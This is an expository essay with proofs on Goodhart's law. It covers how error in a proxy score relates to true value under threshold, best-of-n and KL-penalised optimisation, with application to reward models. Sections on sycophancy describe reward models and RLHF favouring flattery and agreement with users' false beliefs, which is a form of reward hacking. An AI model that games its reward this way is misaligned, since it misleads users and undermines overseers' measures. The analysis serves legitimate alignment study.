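# Goodhart's law and the causes of high proxy scores: when the error in a measure is, and is not, independent of true value

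## Proxy scores, true value and error

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone selects for high scores on it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Familiar cases include universities that judge scientists by citation counts and video platforms that maximise watch time. The same problem arises in machine learning whenever designers train a system against a score that only approximates what they want.

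Goodhart's law was only a saying for decades, but more recently a few researchers have proved theorems about it. Several of the proofs define the score as the true value plus an error and assume that the error is statistically independent of the true value. There is dispute over how much the theorems depend on this assumption and whether real measures satisfy it. Following the dispute requires some notation, a few distinctions from probability theory, and a precise definition of "selecting for high scores".

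Suppose an overseer at a laboratory rates a hundred research plans and adopts the one with the highest rating. She wants the plan that would contribute most, which may not be the one she rated highest.

### A definition and an assumption

A plan's proxy score, U, is the overseer's rating of it, and its true value, V, is what it would actually contribute. The error is the difference, X = U − V. If the overseer rates a plan at 8 and it would contribute 5, the error is 3.

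So U = V + X by definition. This holds for every plan and every rater, even one who scores at random, because X is the difference between U and V. Any claim about how X behaves across plans, such as that it averages zero or is independent of V, is an assumption and can be false. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) first define the discrepancy between measure and goal for any set of proposals, which might be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network. Then, "for simplicity", they assume for most of the paper that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, need independence for some of their theorems but concede that it "seems to be violated in practice". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, aim to avoid this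 assumption.

The subtraction X = U − V only makes sense if U and V share a scale. If the overseer's ratings equal twice the true value plus some noise, then X equals V plus noise, and the error grows with true value only because of the choice of units. Halving all the ratings removes this effect, so settling the scale should come before any argument about the error.

Whether the error is independent of true value also depends on which plans are in the pool. A single plan has only one value of V and one of X, so correlation and independence are defined over a pool of plans, with a probability of drawing each one. This is why El-Mhamdi and Hoang put a probability distribution on their set of proposals. The same overseer's errors might be independent of true value for plans by her own staff, but strongly dependent on it for plans by strangers whose writing is better than their thinking.

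### Unbiased, uncorrelated and independent error

People often confuse three conditions on the error X. The error is *unbiased* if its mean is zero at every level of true value V, so that E[X | V = v] = 0 for all v. It is *uncorrelated* with true value if the covariance of X and V is zero, which rules out only a linear trend. It is *independent* of true value if its whole distribution is the same at every v, so that its mean, its spread and how often it is very large do not depend on V.

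If the variances are finite, an error that is independent of true value is also uncorrelated with it, and so is an unbiased error. Zero correlation implies neither independence nor unbiasedness. For example, an overseer who overrates very weak and very strong plans and underrates middling ones can have an error that is uncorrelated with true value yet biased at every level of it. Independence does not imply unbiasedness either. If she adds two points to every plan's score, the error is independent of true value and biased by two points, but her choice of winner does not change.

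The gap that matters most is the one between uncorrelated and independent. Here is a pool in three lines:

| Share of the pool | True value V | Error X | Rating U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One quarter | 0 | +12 | 12 |
| One quarter | 0 | −12 | −12 |

The overseer rates good plans exactly, but her errors on worthless plans have a spread of 12, so her error is not independent of true value. It is still unbiased, with mean zero at both levels of true value, and its covariance with V is zero. Across the pool, her ratings correlate with true value at about 0.51, which is higher than many real tests achieve, but the plans she rates highest are all worthless.

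She can't detect this from a correlation coefficient. When X and V are uncorrelated, the correlation between U and V depends only on the spread of X relative to that of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the formula ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. A correlation of 0.9 means the error has about half the standard deviation of true value, and 0.99 means about a seventh. She can't tell from either number which plans have the large errors, or how large the largest errors are.

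### Heavy and light tails

The size of the largest errors is a question about the tail of the distribution, that is, about how fast P(X > x) shrinks as x grows. A tail is *heavy* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, and *light* otherwise. In symbols, the definition that Kwa and colleagues use calls X heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0, however small. Three standard distributions show how far apart tails can be:

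| Distribution of X | Exceeds 2 | Exceeds 4 | Exceeds 8 | Exceeds 9, given that it exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 0.02% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 64 | 79% |

The normal and exponential tails are light, and the power law is heavy. The last column matters most for what follows. Under a normal tail, the chance of a further unit of error shrinks quickly as the error grows. Under an exponential tail, it stays the same, so an error above 8 has a 37% chance of exceeding 9, and an error above 800 has a 37% chance of exceeding 801. Under a power law, the chance rises as the error grows, and an error above 100 has a 98% chance of exceeding 101. So when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large,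 usually one of them is extreme, whereas when the sum of two normal quantities is very large, both tend to contribute. The theorems about independent error depend largely on this difference.

Strictly speaking, a score with an upper limit, such as an overseer's rating from 1 to 10, cannot be heavy-tailed. Neither can any score over a finite set of texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them over their actual range.

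### Three models of optimisation

"Optimising for U" could mean many things, but the literature mostly uses three models. Each starts with a pool of options and shifts probability towards those with high scores.

The simplest selection rule keeps every option whose proxy score U is at least a threshold t. The quantity of interest is the average true value of the options kept, E[V | U ≥ t]. Raising t increases selection pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same procedure by the fraction kept, such as the top 1%. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the procedure could represent an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. In the three-line pool above, the average true value is 5 before any selection. A threshold of 10 removes the plans rated −12 and raises the average to 6.7. A threshold of 12 lowers it to zero.

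*Best of n* is closer to what the overseer does. It means drawing n options at random and taking the one with the highest score. Engineers use it on language models: a reference model writes n answers to a prompt, a learned reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. A larger n means stronger selection pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In the overseer's pool, even n = 10 makes the highest-scoring plan a worthless one 94% of the time.

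The remaining model describes training. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, as a language model does for texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a policy so that its outputs score well on a reward model, and they commonly add a penalty for straying from the reference policy that they started with. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

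$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two agree and grows as P puts weight on outputs that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Keeping only the top quarter of a pool, for example, costs log 4, about 1.4 nats, and keeping only the top 1% costs log 100, about 4.6. Training with the penalty then means looking for the policy π that maximises

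$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets how much a nat costs. Low β means strong selection pressure.

This problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt, in which π*(x) is proportional to π₀(x)·e^(U(x)/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves it in a few lines. Substituting the formula for π* turns the objective into β log Z − β·D_KL(π‖π*), where Z is the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If the overseer's pool is the reference,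 a β of 10 raises the share of good plans from 50% to 60%, which is close to the maximum. At β = 1 the share has fallen to 21%, and it approaches zero as β decreases further.

KL divergence applies to all three procedures, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it to measure selection pressure for both best of n and tilting. Many papers give the divergence of best of n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best of n for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against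 using it to compare methods.

Each of the three models multiplies an option's probability by a factor that depends only on its score U, so options with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. The average true value after optimisation therefore depends on how probability is distributed across scores and on E[V | U = u], the average true value of options that score u. The optimiser controls the distribution, while the relation between X and V in the pool of options determines E[V | U = u]. Actual training can depart from these models because it may not reach the exact optimum and may find some kinds of high-scoring output more easily than others.

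### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The link between U and V can fail in more than one way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops Scott Garrabrant's earlier division of these failures into four types.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches options unlike those used to check the measure, and the earlier relation between score and true value fails there, as when an instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its relation to the goal, like a teacher who raises her pupils' marks by editing them. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else with different goals exploits the measure, as in the story from colonial India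 of people who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The assumption that error is independent of true value applies to regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant model this kind as true value plus normally distributed noise, and Gao and colleagues describe its simplest case as a true reward plus independent noise. Extremal effects don't fit the assumption, because the relation between error and true value changes from one region of the pool to another. Causal and adversarial effects fit it even less well, because optimising, or someone's response to it, changes the pool itself. An error that was independent of true value when the overseer checked it may no longer be independent when she chooses. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four kinds often occur together.

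## Shared and proxy-only properties

The error in an overseer's score has causes. For example, she may give a plan extra points because it is well written or because its author praises her earlier work. Tracing the error to such properties shows why it can correlate with true value, and when it does not.

### A model with weights

Suppose every plan has some amount Zᵢ of each of several properties, counted from the average of the pool. Suppose also that these amounts are independent, so that knowing how clear a plan is tells nothing about how flattering it is. One unit of property i adds vᵢ to the plan's true value and xᵢ to the overseer's error, so it adds uᵢ = vᵢ + xᵢ to her rating. Summing over the properties gives

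$$V=\sum_i v_iZ_i,\qquad X=\sum_i x_iZ_i,\qquad U=\sum_i u_iZ_i.$$

A *shared property* raises both the rating and the true value, so uᵢ and vᵢ are both positive. A *proxy-only property* raises the rating and leaves the true value unchanged, so uᵢ is positive and vᵢ is zero.

The covariance of V and X contains a term vᵢxⱼ·Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) for every pair of properties. Because different properties are independent, all the terms with i ≠ j vanish, which leaves

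$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)=\sum_i v_i\,x_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_i).$$

A property contributes to this sum only if it has non-zero weight in both V and X. If no property does, V and X depend on separate sets of properties, so the error is independent of true value, not just uncorrelated with it.

The error X can still depend on the true value V after properties are sorted into shared and proxy-only ones. A shared property stays out of the error only if its xᵢ is zero, meaning the overseer gives it exactly the weight it deserves. If she overrates clear writing even slightly, clear writing enters both V and X. Overrating every shared property by the same factor only changes the units, so the dependence comes from overrating some shared properties relative to others.

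The terms of the sum can also cancel. If an overseer overrates clear writing and underrates sound reasoning, her error may have zero covariance with V even though both properties enter both quantities. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable with non-zero weight in both is normally distributed. So cancellation makes the error independent of V if all the shared properties are normal, and only uncorrelated with it otherwise.

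Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted a model of this kind to human judgements. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted the human choice from a weighted sum of the differences. This was right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, close to the 72% or so achieved by a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs both made an answer more likely to win, and no single property changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points. These weights are estimates of uᵢ. Dividing uᵢ into vᵢ and xᵢ takes a separate judgement of what makes an answer good, which preference data alone don't provide.

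### Three properties of a research plan

Suppose the overseer's ratings depend on three independent properties, each with a variance of 1:

| Property | Adds to true value (v) | Adds to error (x) | Adds to rating (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear writing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flattery | 0 | 2 | 2 |

She gives reasoning the right amount of credit, gives clear writing twice the credit it deserves, and awards two points per unit of flattery, which is worth nothing. Only clear writing enters both V and X, so Cov(V, X) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of V is 1.25, that of X is 4.25, and that of U is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The covariance of U and V is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and their correlation is about 0.55.

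If the three properties are normally distributed, the average true value of plans rises linearly with their rating, with slope Cov(U, V)/Var(U) = 1.5/6 = 0.25. Each extra point of rating therefore comes with an average of 0.25 points of true value, and the rest is error, mostly from flattery. A plan that scores 6 points above average has, on average, one extra unit of reasoning, one of clear writing and two of flattery. The flattery accounts for four of those six points, and the plan's true value is only 1.5 points above average.

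Economists call this slope the reliability of a measure. In *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, Bound and Krueger (1989) interpret it as the share of a change in the measured quantity that is real. They compared the earnings American heads of household reported in a survey with employers' reports to the Social Security Administration, which they treated as the true values. Reliability was 0.82 for men and 0.92 for women. For year-to-year changes in earnings, calculated from the same reports, it fell to 0.65 and 0.81. Reliability, like correlation, depends on both the measure and the pool. The overseer's ratings, with a reliability of 0.25, are much worse than either set of survey answers.

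The value of vᵢ affects the slope but not what an optimiser selects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when developers train a model with a KL penalty and weak selection pressure, the average amount of any property changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. In the property model, that covariance is uᵢ·Var(Zᵢ). Training on the overseer's ratings would thus increase flattery twice as fast as sound reasoning. It would have no effect on a property that all the outputs had to the same degree, because its variance would be zero.

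### Splitting the error by regression

The overseer's error is correlated with true value, but a regression can separate the part that follows V from the rest. Write

$$X=\beta V+e,\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad U=(1+\beta)V+e.$$

Here β is the slope of a regression, not the coefficient on KL divergence it denoted earlier. The remainder e is uncorrelated with V by construction. In the example, β = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the variance of e is 4.25 − 0.2² × 1.25 = 4.2. The rating is therefore U = 1.2V + e. The true value accounts for 1.8 of the rating's variance of 6, and the remainder accounts for 4.2.

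As long as β is above −1, the correlation between error and true value amounts to a choice of units. Dividing the ratings by 1 + β gives

$$\frac{U}{1+\beta}=V+\frac{e}{1+\beta},$$

which is true value plus an uncorrelated error. The order of the plans stays the same, and so does the winner. In the example the overseer divides by 1.2, and the new error has a variance of about 2.9. The rescaling costs more as β approaches −1. At β = −0.9, the signal from V shrinks to a tenth of its size, and restoring it multiplies e by ten.

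Values of β between −1 and 0 are common in real measurements. They can arise when the overseer overlooks a property that affects true value. If a plan's low cost adds to its true value but not to her rating, then u = 0 and x = −v, and the property lowers the covariance. Bound and Krueger found a negative correlation of this kind in their survey, where high earners tended to understate their earnings relative to low earners.

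Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, divides measurement error into added noise, which is independent of the true value, and missing signal, which is variation in the true value that the measurer's information does not capture. Missing signal lowers β by its share of the true value's variance. If an agency published the same growth rate every quarter, it would miss all of the signal, and β would be −1. Nalewaik estimates that measured US GDP growth after 1984 misses at least 30% of the variance of true growth, which in his model puts β at −0.3 or lower.

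A score with a negative β can still be a good one. Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider survey respondents who give their best estimate based on what they know. The error in such an estimate is uncorrelated with the answer but necessarily correlated with the truth. An overseer who rated plans this way would have a β below zero unless she knew everything relevant, because her ratings would vary less than the plans' true values. Yet a plan she rated one point higher would have a true value one point higher on average, four times the difference in the example, where β is positive.

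At β = −1, U = e, so the overseer's ratings have no linear relation to true value, and changing their units cannot recover one. When β is below −1, Cov(U, V) = (1 + β)·Var(V) is negative, and under normality expected true value falls as the rating rises.

A β of −1 or less is possible only if the error varies at least as much as the true value, because Var(X) = β²·Var(V) + Var(e). This explains a condition in a result of Majka and El-Mhamdi. They prove that when V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the average true value above a high threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. The factor is the slope used above, which in terms of V and X is

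$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}.$$

If V has a larger variance than the error, the numerator is positive whatever the covariance. The overseer's error has more than three times the variance of V, so this condition isn't met, but her β is above −1, so her slope is still positive.

### What the regression leaves out

The remainder e has no linear trend in V, but it may still depend on V. It does in the earlier pool of good and worthless plans, where β is zero and e is the whole error.

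The same thing can happen with independent properties. In the three-property example, e works out as −0.2 times reasoning plus 0.4 times clear writing plus 2 times flattery. Reasoning and clear writing therefore enter both e and V. If both are normal, their contributions cancel and e is independent of V. Suppose instead that reasoning is either sound (+1) or unsound (−1), and writing either clear (+1) or unclear (−1), with equal chances. Every variance and covariance in the example stays the same. Averaging over flattery gives:

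| Reasoning | Writing | True value V | Average e | Average rating U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Clear | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Sound | Unclear | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Unsound | Clear | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unsound | Unclear | −1.5 | −0.2 | −2 |

The covariance of e and V is zero, but e is biased at every level of true value. Sound plans in muddled prose receive the same average rating as unsound plans in clear prose, even though their true values differ by one point. Dividing the ratings by 1.2 leaves the two averages equal.

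β and the variance of e also don't describe the shape of the error. In Bound and Krueger's survey, the standard deviation of the errors was more than three times their interquartile range (the width of the middle half), compared with about three quarters of the interquartile range in a normal distribution. Most people reported their earnings nearly correctly, but a few were far off. What happens at extreme scores depends on the shape of the error.

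### Properties that raise the score and lower the value

None of the properties in the example reduces a plan's true value. If every property is either shared or proxy-only, and the properties are independent, selecting for high ratings may bring no benefit, but it can't cause harmful over-optimisation, in which selection lowers the average true value. This follows from a result often called Harris's inequality: two quantities that never fall as any of several independent variables rises can't be negatively correlated. V is one such quantity, and whether U passes a threshold t is another, so E[V | U ≥ t] is at least E[V]. This holds for every threshold and every distribution of the properties, as long as V has a finite average.

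*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, reports a similar limit for independent error. The post leaves out cases where optimising a proxy drives true value to minus infinity, since they can't arise under its assumptions. A model used to determine whether selection can do harm therefore needs a third class, *harmful properties*, which raise the score and lower the true value. In symbols, v is negative and x is larger than −v, so u is still positive.

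Suppose some authors hide the risks of their plans. Each unit of concealment adds one point to the overseer's rating, and it lowers true value because nobody prepares for what might go wrong. Adding this fourth independent property to the example, again with a variance of 1, gives the following results for different amounts of damage:

| True value lost per unit of concealment | β | True value gained per extra point of rating |
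|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.78 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.10 | −0.07 |

The last column again assumes normality. The ratings are identical in all four rows, so the overseer can't tell from them which row applies.

A proxy-only property can have the same effect if it is not independent of the other properties. Suppose authors with weak arguments flatter more, and the correlation between reasoning and flattery is −0.9. The covariance of U and V in the original example then falls from 1.5 to −0.3, so selecting for high ratings lowers true value, even though flattery itself does not reduce it.

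Work on reward models often divides properties into only two classes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal factors, which determine the true reward, from spurious ones such as length, which have no influence on it. In its theoretical analysis, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) models the true reward as a polynomial in which every term involving a spurious attribute has a coefficient of zero. The polynomial can include products of two causal attributes, so clear writing could be worth more in a sound plan than in an unsound one. The additive model above excludes this. But if extra length is padding, it wastes the reader's time, so its weight should be negative, not zero.

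*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how people and models respond to five such properties: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one property at a time, and the study compared the choices of reward models with the majority choice of three human judges. Averaged over the five, having more of a property correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's preference and at −0.12 with the human preference. If the human majority stands for true value, these properties are, on average, mildly harmful.

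The average combines quite different results. Human judges mostly liked list formatting too, which makes it a shared property. They were about evenly split on sycophantic answers, while language model judges chose those answers roughly 75–85% of the time, so sycophancy looks proxy-only for the language models. Jargon and vagueness are the best candidates for harmful properties, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. However, each property had only 100 pairs. Human judges can also mistake jargon for expertise, and if they did so here, these figures understate the damage.

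Some properties belong to different classes in different cases. Agreeing with a user is helpful if the user is right and harmful if the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models questions in which the user stated a false belief, with 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, where agreement was therefore a harmful property, and lower on the rest. Best-of-n selection made agreement more frequent on the first group of questions and less frequent on the second, as the paper's covariance result would suggest.

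Whether agreeing with the user raises an answer's score also depends on the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. It then calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, the difference was 14.2 percentage points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries, it was 4.1 points for valid factual claims and −2.3 for invalid moral ones, so these annotators slightly penalised agreement with invalid moral claims.

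In the property model, the weight v of agreement is an average over the pool. Suppose agreeing adds a point of true value when the user is right and subtracts one when the user is wrong. If users are right eight times out of ten, v is 0.6 and agreement counts as a shared property. Raters have good reason to reward it, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on their choices may learn to associate reward with agreement in general. If the same model serves users who are right only two times out of ten, v is −0.6.

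## What follows if the error is independent

An error that is independent of true value is the easiest kind to analyse. An overseer makes such an error if they overrate flattery but good and bad plans contain equal amounts of it. Selecting for high scores then never lowers the average true value. How much it raises the average depends mostly on the tail of the error's distribution.

### Why selection cannot hurt

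Take any rule that multiplies the probability of an option with score u by a weight w(u), where w never falls as u rises. An option with true value v scores v + X, so its average weight is

$$g(v)=\mathbb{E}[\,w(v+X)\,].$$

This step relies on independence because X must have the same distribution at every v. Adding a point of true value then adds a point to every score the option might get, so g never falls as v rises. If low-value options had larger errors, g could fall.

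Now draw two options at random from the pool, with true values V and V′. The product (V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′)) is never negative, because the option with the higher true value has at least as high an average weight. The expectation of the product is 2(E[V·g(V)] − E[V]·E[g(V)]), so this is not negative either. Dividing by E[g(V)] gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V\,g(V)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(V)]}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V].$$

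The left side is the average true value after selection, and the right side is the average before it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to the 2023 Alignment Forum post on when Goodhart's law is catastrophic, proves this for selection by threshold and concludes that optimisation then gives a plan "no worse than random".

The proof still works if we replace V with "V is above c", for any level c. Selection therefore can't lower the chance of exceeding any given level of true value, so terrible plans are no more common among the winners than in the pool.

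All three models of optimisation use a weight that never falls with the score:

| Procedure | Weight on an option that scores u |
|---|---|
| Threshold t | 1 if u ≥ t, otherwise 0 |
| Best of n | n·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(u) is the share of the pool scoring below u |
| KL-penalised optimum | e^(u/β), up to a constant |

The second row assumes that no two options tie. The third assumes that the average of e^(U/β) over the pool is finite, since otherwise no optimum exists.

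Best of n is also a threshold rule, with the runner-up's score as a random threshold. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from all the options in the pool that score higher. On average, the top 2/(n + 1) of the pool is above the threshold, so results about very high thresholds carry over to very large n.

The result doesn't cover a rule that selects only plans with one exact score. Suppose half the plans are good (V = +1), half are bad (V = −1), and the overseer adds three points to a random half of each group. The possible ratings are −1, 1, 2 and 4, and every plan rated exactly 2 is bad. *Updating Toward the Signal*, by Chambers and Healy, shows that this can't happen if true value and an unbiased error both have symmetric densities with a single peak. The average true value at any exact score then lies between the pool's average and that score.

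### How the tail of the error sets the gain

Keep the pool of good and bad plans, but let the error be continuous. The average true value before selection is 0, and the most that selection can achieve is 1. With a threshold of t, a good plan passes if its error is at least t − 1, and a bad plan passes if its error is at least t + 1. If good plans pass r times as often as bad ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]=\frac{r-1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{P(X\ge t-1)}{P(X\ge t+1)}.$$

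The three error distributions from the earlier table of tails give very different results:

| Distribution of the error | t = 3 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = e^(−x) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Standard normal | 0.997 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

A bad plan always needs two more points of error than a good one to pass the threshold. Under the normal distribution, those extra points become less likely as the threshold rises, and at t = 3 good plans already pass about 720 times as often as bad ones. Under the exponential, the ratio is always e², about 7.4. Under the power law, it falls from 4 at t = 3 to 1.04 at t = 100, because an error of 101 is almost as common as an error of 99.

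Mild selection helps under the power law. The average true value of the plans kept climbs from 0 to 0.80 as the threshold t rises to 2, which keeps 56% of the plans, and then declines as 2t/(t² + 1). At a threshold of 100, which keeps about one plan in 10,000, the average is about 0.02, a fortieth of what it was at a threshold of 2.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a model's answers are either right or wrong and the scores of each kind are normally distributed. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy under best-of-n sampling first rises and then falls as n grows. An independent error gives both kinds the same spread, so this reversal can't occur. The paper's estimate of the n at which accuracy starts to fall goes to infinity as the two spreads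 approach each other.

### Light-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of these results in the theorems that they number 4 to 6. Theorem 4 concerns training with a KL penalty. It assumes that

- X and V are independent and both have light tails,
- V has no upper limit, and
- U has a continuous distribution.

As the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, the expected true value of the optimal policy then goes to infinity.

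The paper's proof is circular because its last line uses the limit it is meant to establish. Independence allows a shorter proof. The optimal policy multiplies an option's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). Since V and X are independent, e^(X/β) has the same average at every level of V, and that average cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Training on the proxy therefore produces exactly the same distribution of V as training on true value would at the same β.

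It remains to show that training on V works. The penalised objective for V has a maximum of β·log E[e^(V/β)], where the average is over the reference policy. Expected true value is at least as large as this maximum, because the penalty only subtracts from it. For any level c,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]\;\ge\;\beta\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{V/\beta}\right]\;\ge\;c+\beta\log P(V>c).$$

As β goes to zero, the right side approaches c. V has no upper limit, so c can be as large as one likes.

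The error still increases the KL divergence needed for a given gain in true value. If V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, training raises average true value by 1/β, just as it would without any error, but the KL divergence is 5/(2β²) nats instead of 1/(2β²). At a fixed KL divergence, the gain is about 45% of what an error-free score would give.

Theorem 4 also requires somewhat lighter tails than its wording suggests. The paper's definition counts an exponential tail as light, but if the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite for every β up to 1. No optimal policy exists at those values, so β cannot go to zero. With the good and bad plans, the optimal policy for β above 1 has an average true value of tanh(1/β), which approaches 0.76 as β falls to 1, the same ceiling as for thresholds.

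Theorem 6 covers thresholds. It assumes that

- X and V are independent,
- P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and
- V has a finite mean and no upper limit.

Then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity. A normal error meets the second condition, but an exponential error doesn't, because its ratio stays constant (0.37 when the mean is 1). If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average true value approaches 1 as the threshold rises. The theorem's only condition on the tail of V is that V has a finite mean.

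The proof picks any level c and shows that the average true value eventually exceeds it. An option with V below c needs an error of more than t − c to pass, while t − c − 1 is enough for any option with V above c + 1. Because of independence, both kinds of option draw their errors from the same distribution. Among the options that pass, the ratio of the low group to the high group is therefore at most

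$$\frac{P(X>t-c)}{P(X>t-c-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{P(V>c+1)},$$

which goes to zero by the second condition.

A vanishing low group could still drag down the average if its members kept getting worse. The proof rules this out by using independence again. Applied within the low group, the no-harm result shows that selection can't push the group's average below its starting value, q = E[V | V < c]. Options between c and c + 1 average at least c, and those above c + 1 average more than c + 1. Once the ratio of low to high options is below 1/(c − q), the overall average is above c. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that any fixed step would work in place of one point.

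### Heavy-tailed error

Theorem 5 describes the opposite outcome. Its conditions are that

- X and V are independent,
- V has a finite mean,
- X is *subexponential*, meaning that for two independent draws X₁ and X₂ of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) goes to 2 as x grows, and
- for some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to E[V], which is catastrophic Goodhart. Under strong selection, the chosen option is on average no better or worse than a random one from the pool. If the pool is a language model's outputs before training, the optimised model ends up with the same average true value it started with.

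The third condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. The limit is 2 because a very large sum almost always comes from one very large draw, and either draw can be the large one. Subexponential distributions include power laws, log-normal distributions, and distributions whose tails shrink like e^(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1. The fourth condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor.

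For the proof, write F̄(x) for P(X > x) and f for the density of V, which Kwa and colleagues assume exists for convenience. An option with true value v passes with probability F̄(t − v). Relative to an option with true value 0, its chance is

$$Q_t(v)=\frac{\bar F(t-v)}{\bar F(t)},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[V\mid U>t]=\frac{\int v\,f(v)\,Q_t(v)\,dv}{\int f(v)\,Q_t(v)\,dv}.$$

These formulas rely on independence, because they use the same function F̄ for every v. If Q were 1 everywhere, the fraction would equal E[V]. The proof shows that the effect of Q's departures from 1 on the fraction goes to zero as t grows. It splits the range of V with a function h(t) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that F̄(t − h(t))/F̄(t) goes to 1. Subexponential tails are flat enough for such a function to exist.

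| Range of V | Why the range has no effect in the limit | Does the bound need independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | These values are rare, and such options pass less often than options with V = 0 | Yes, since otherwise bad options could have larger errors and pass more often |
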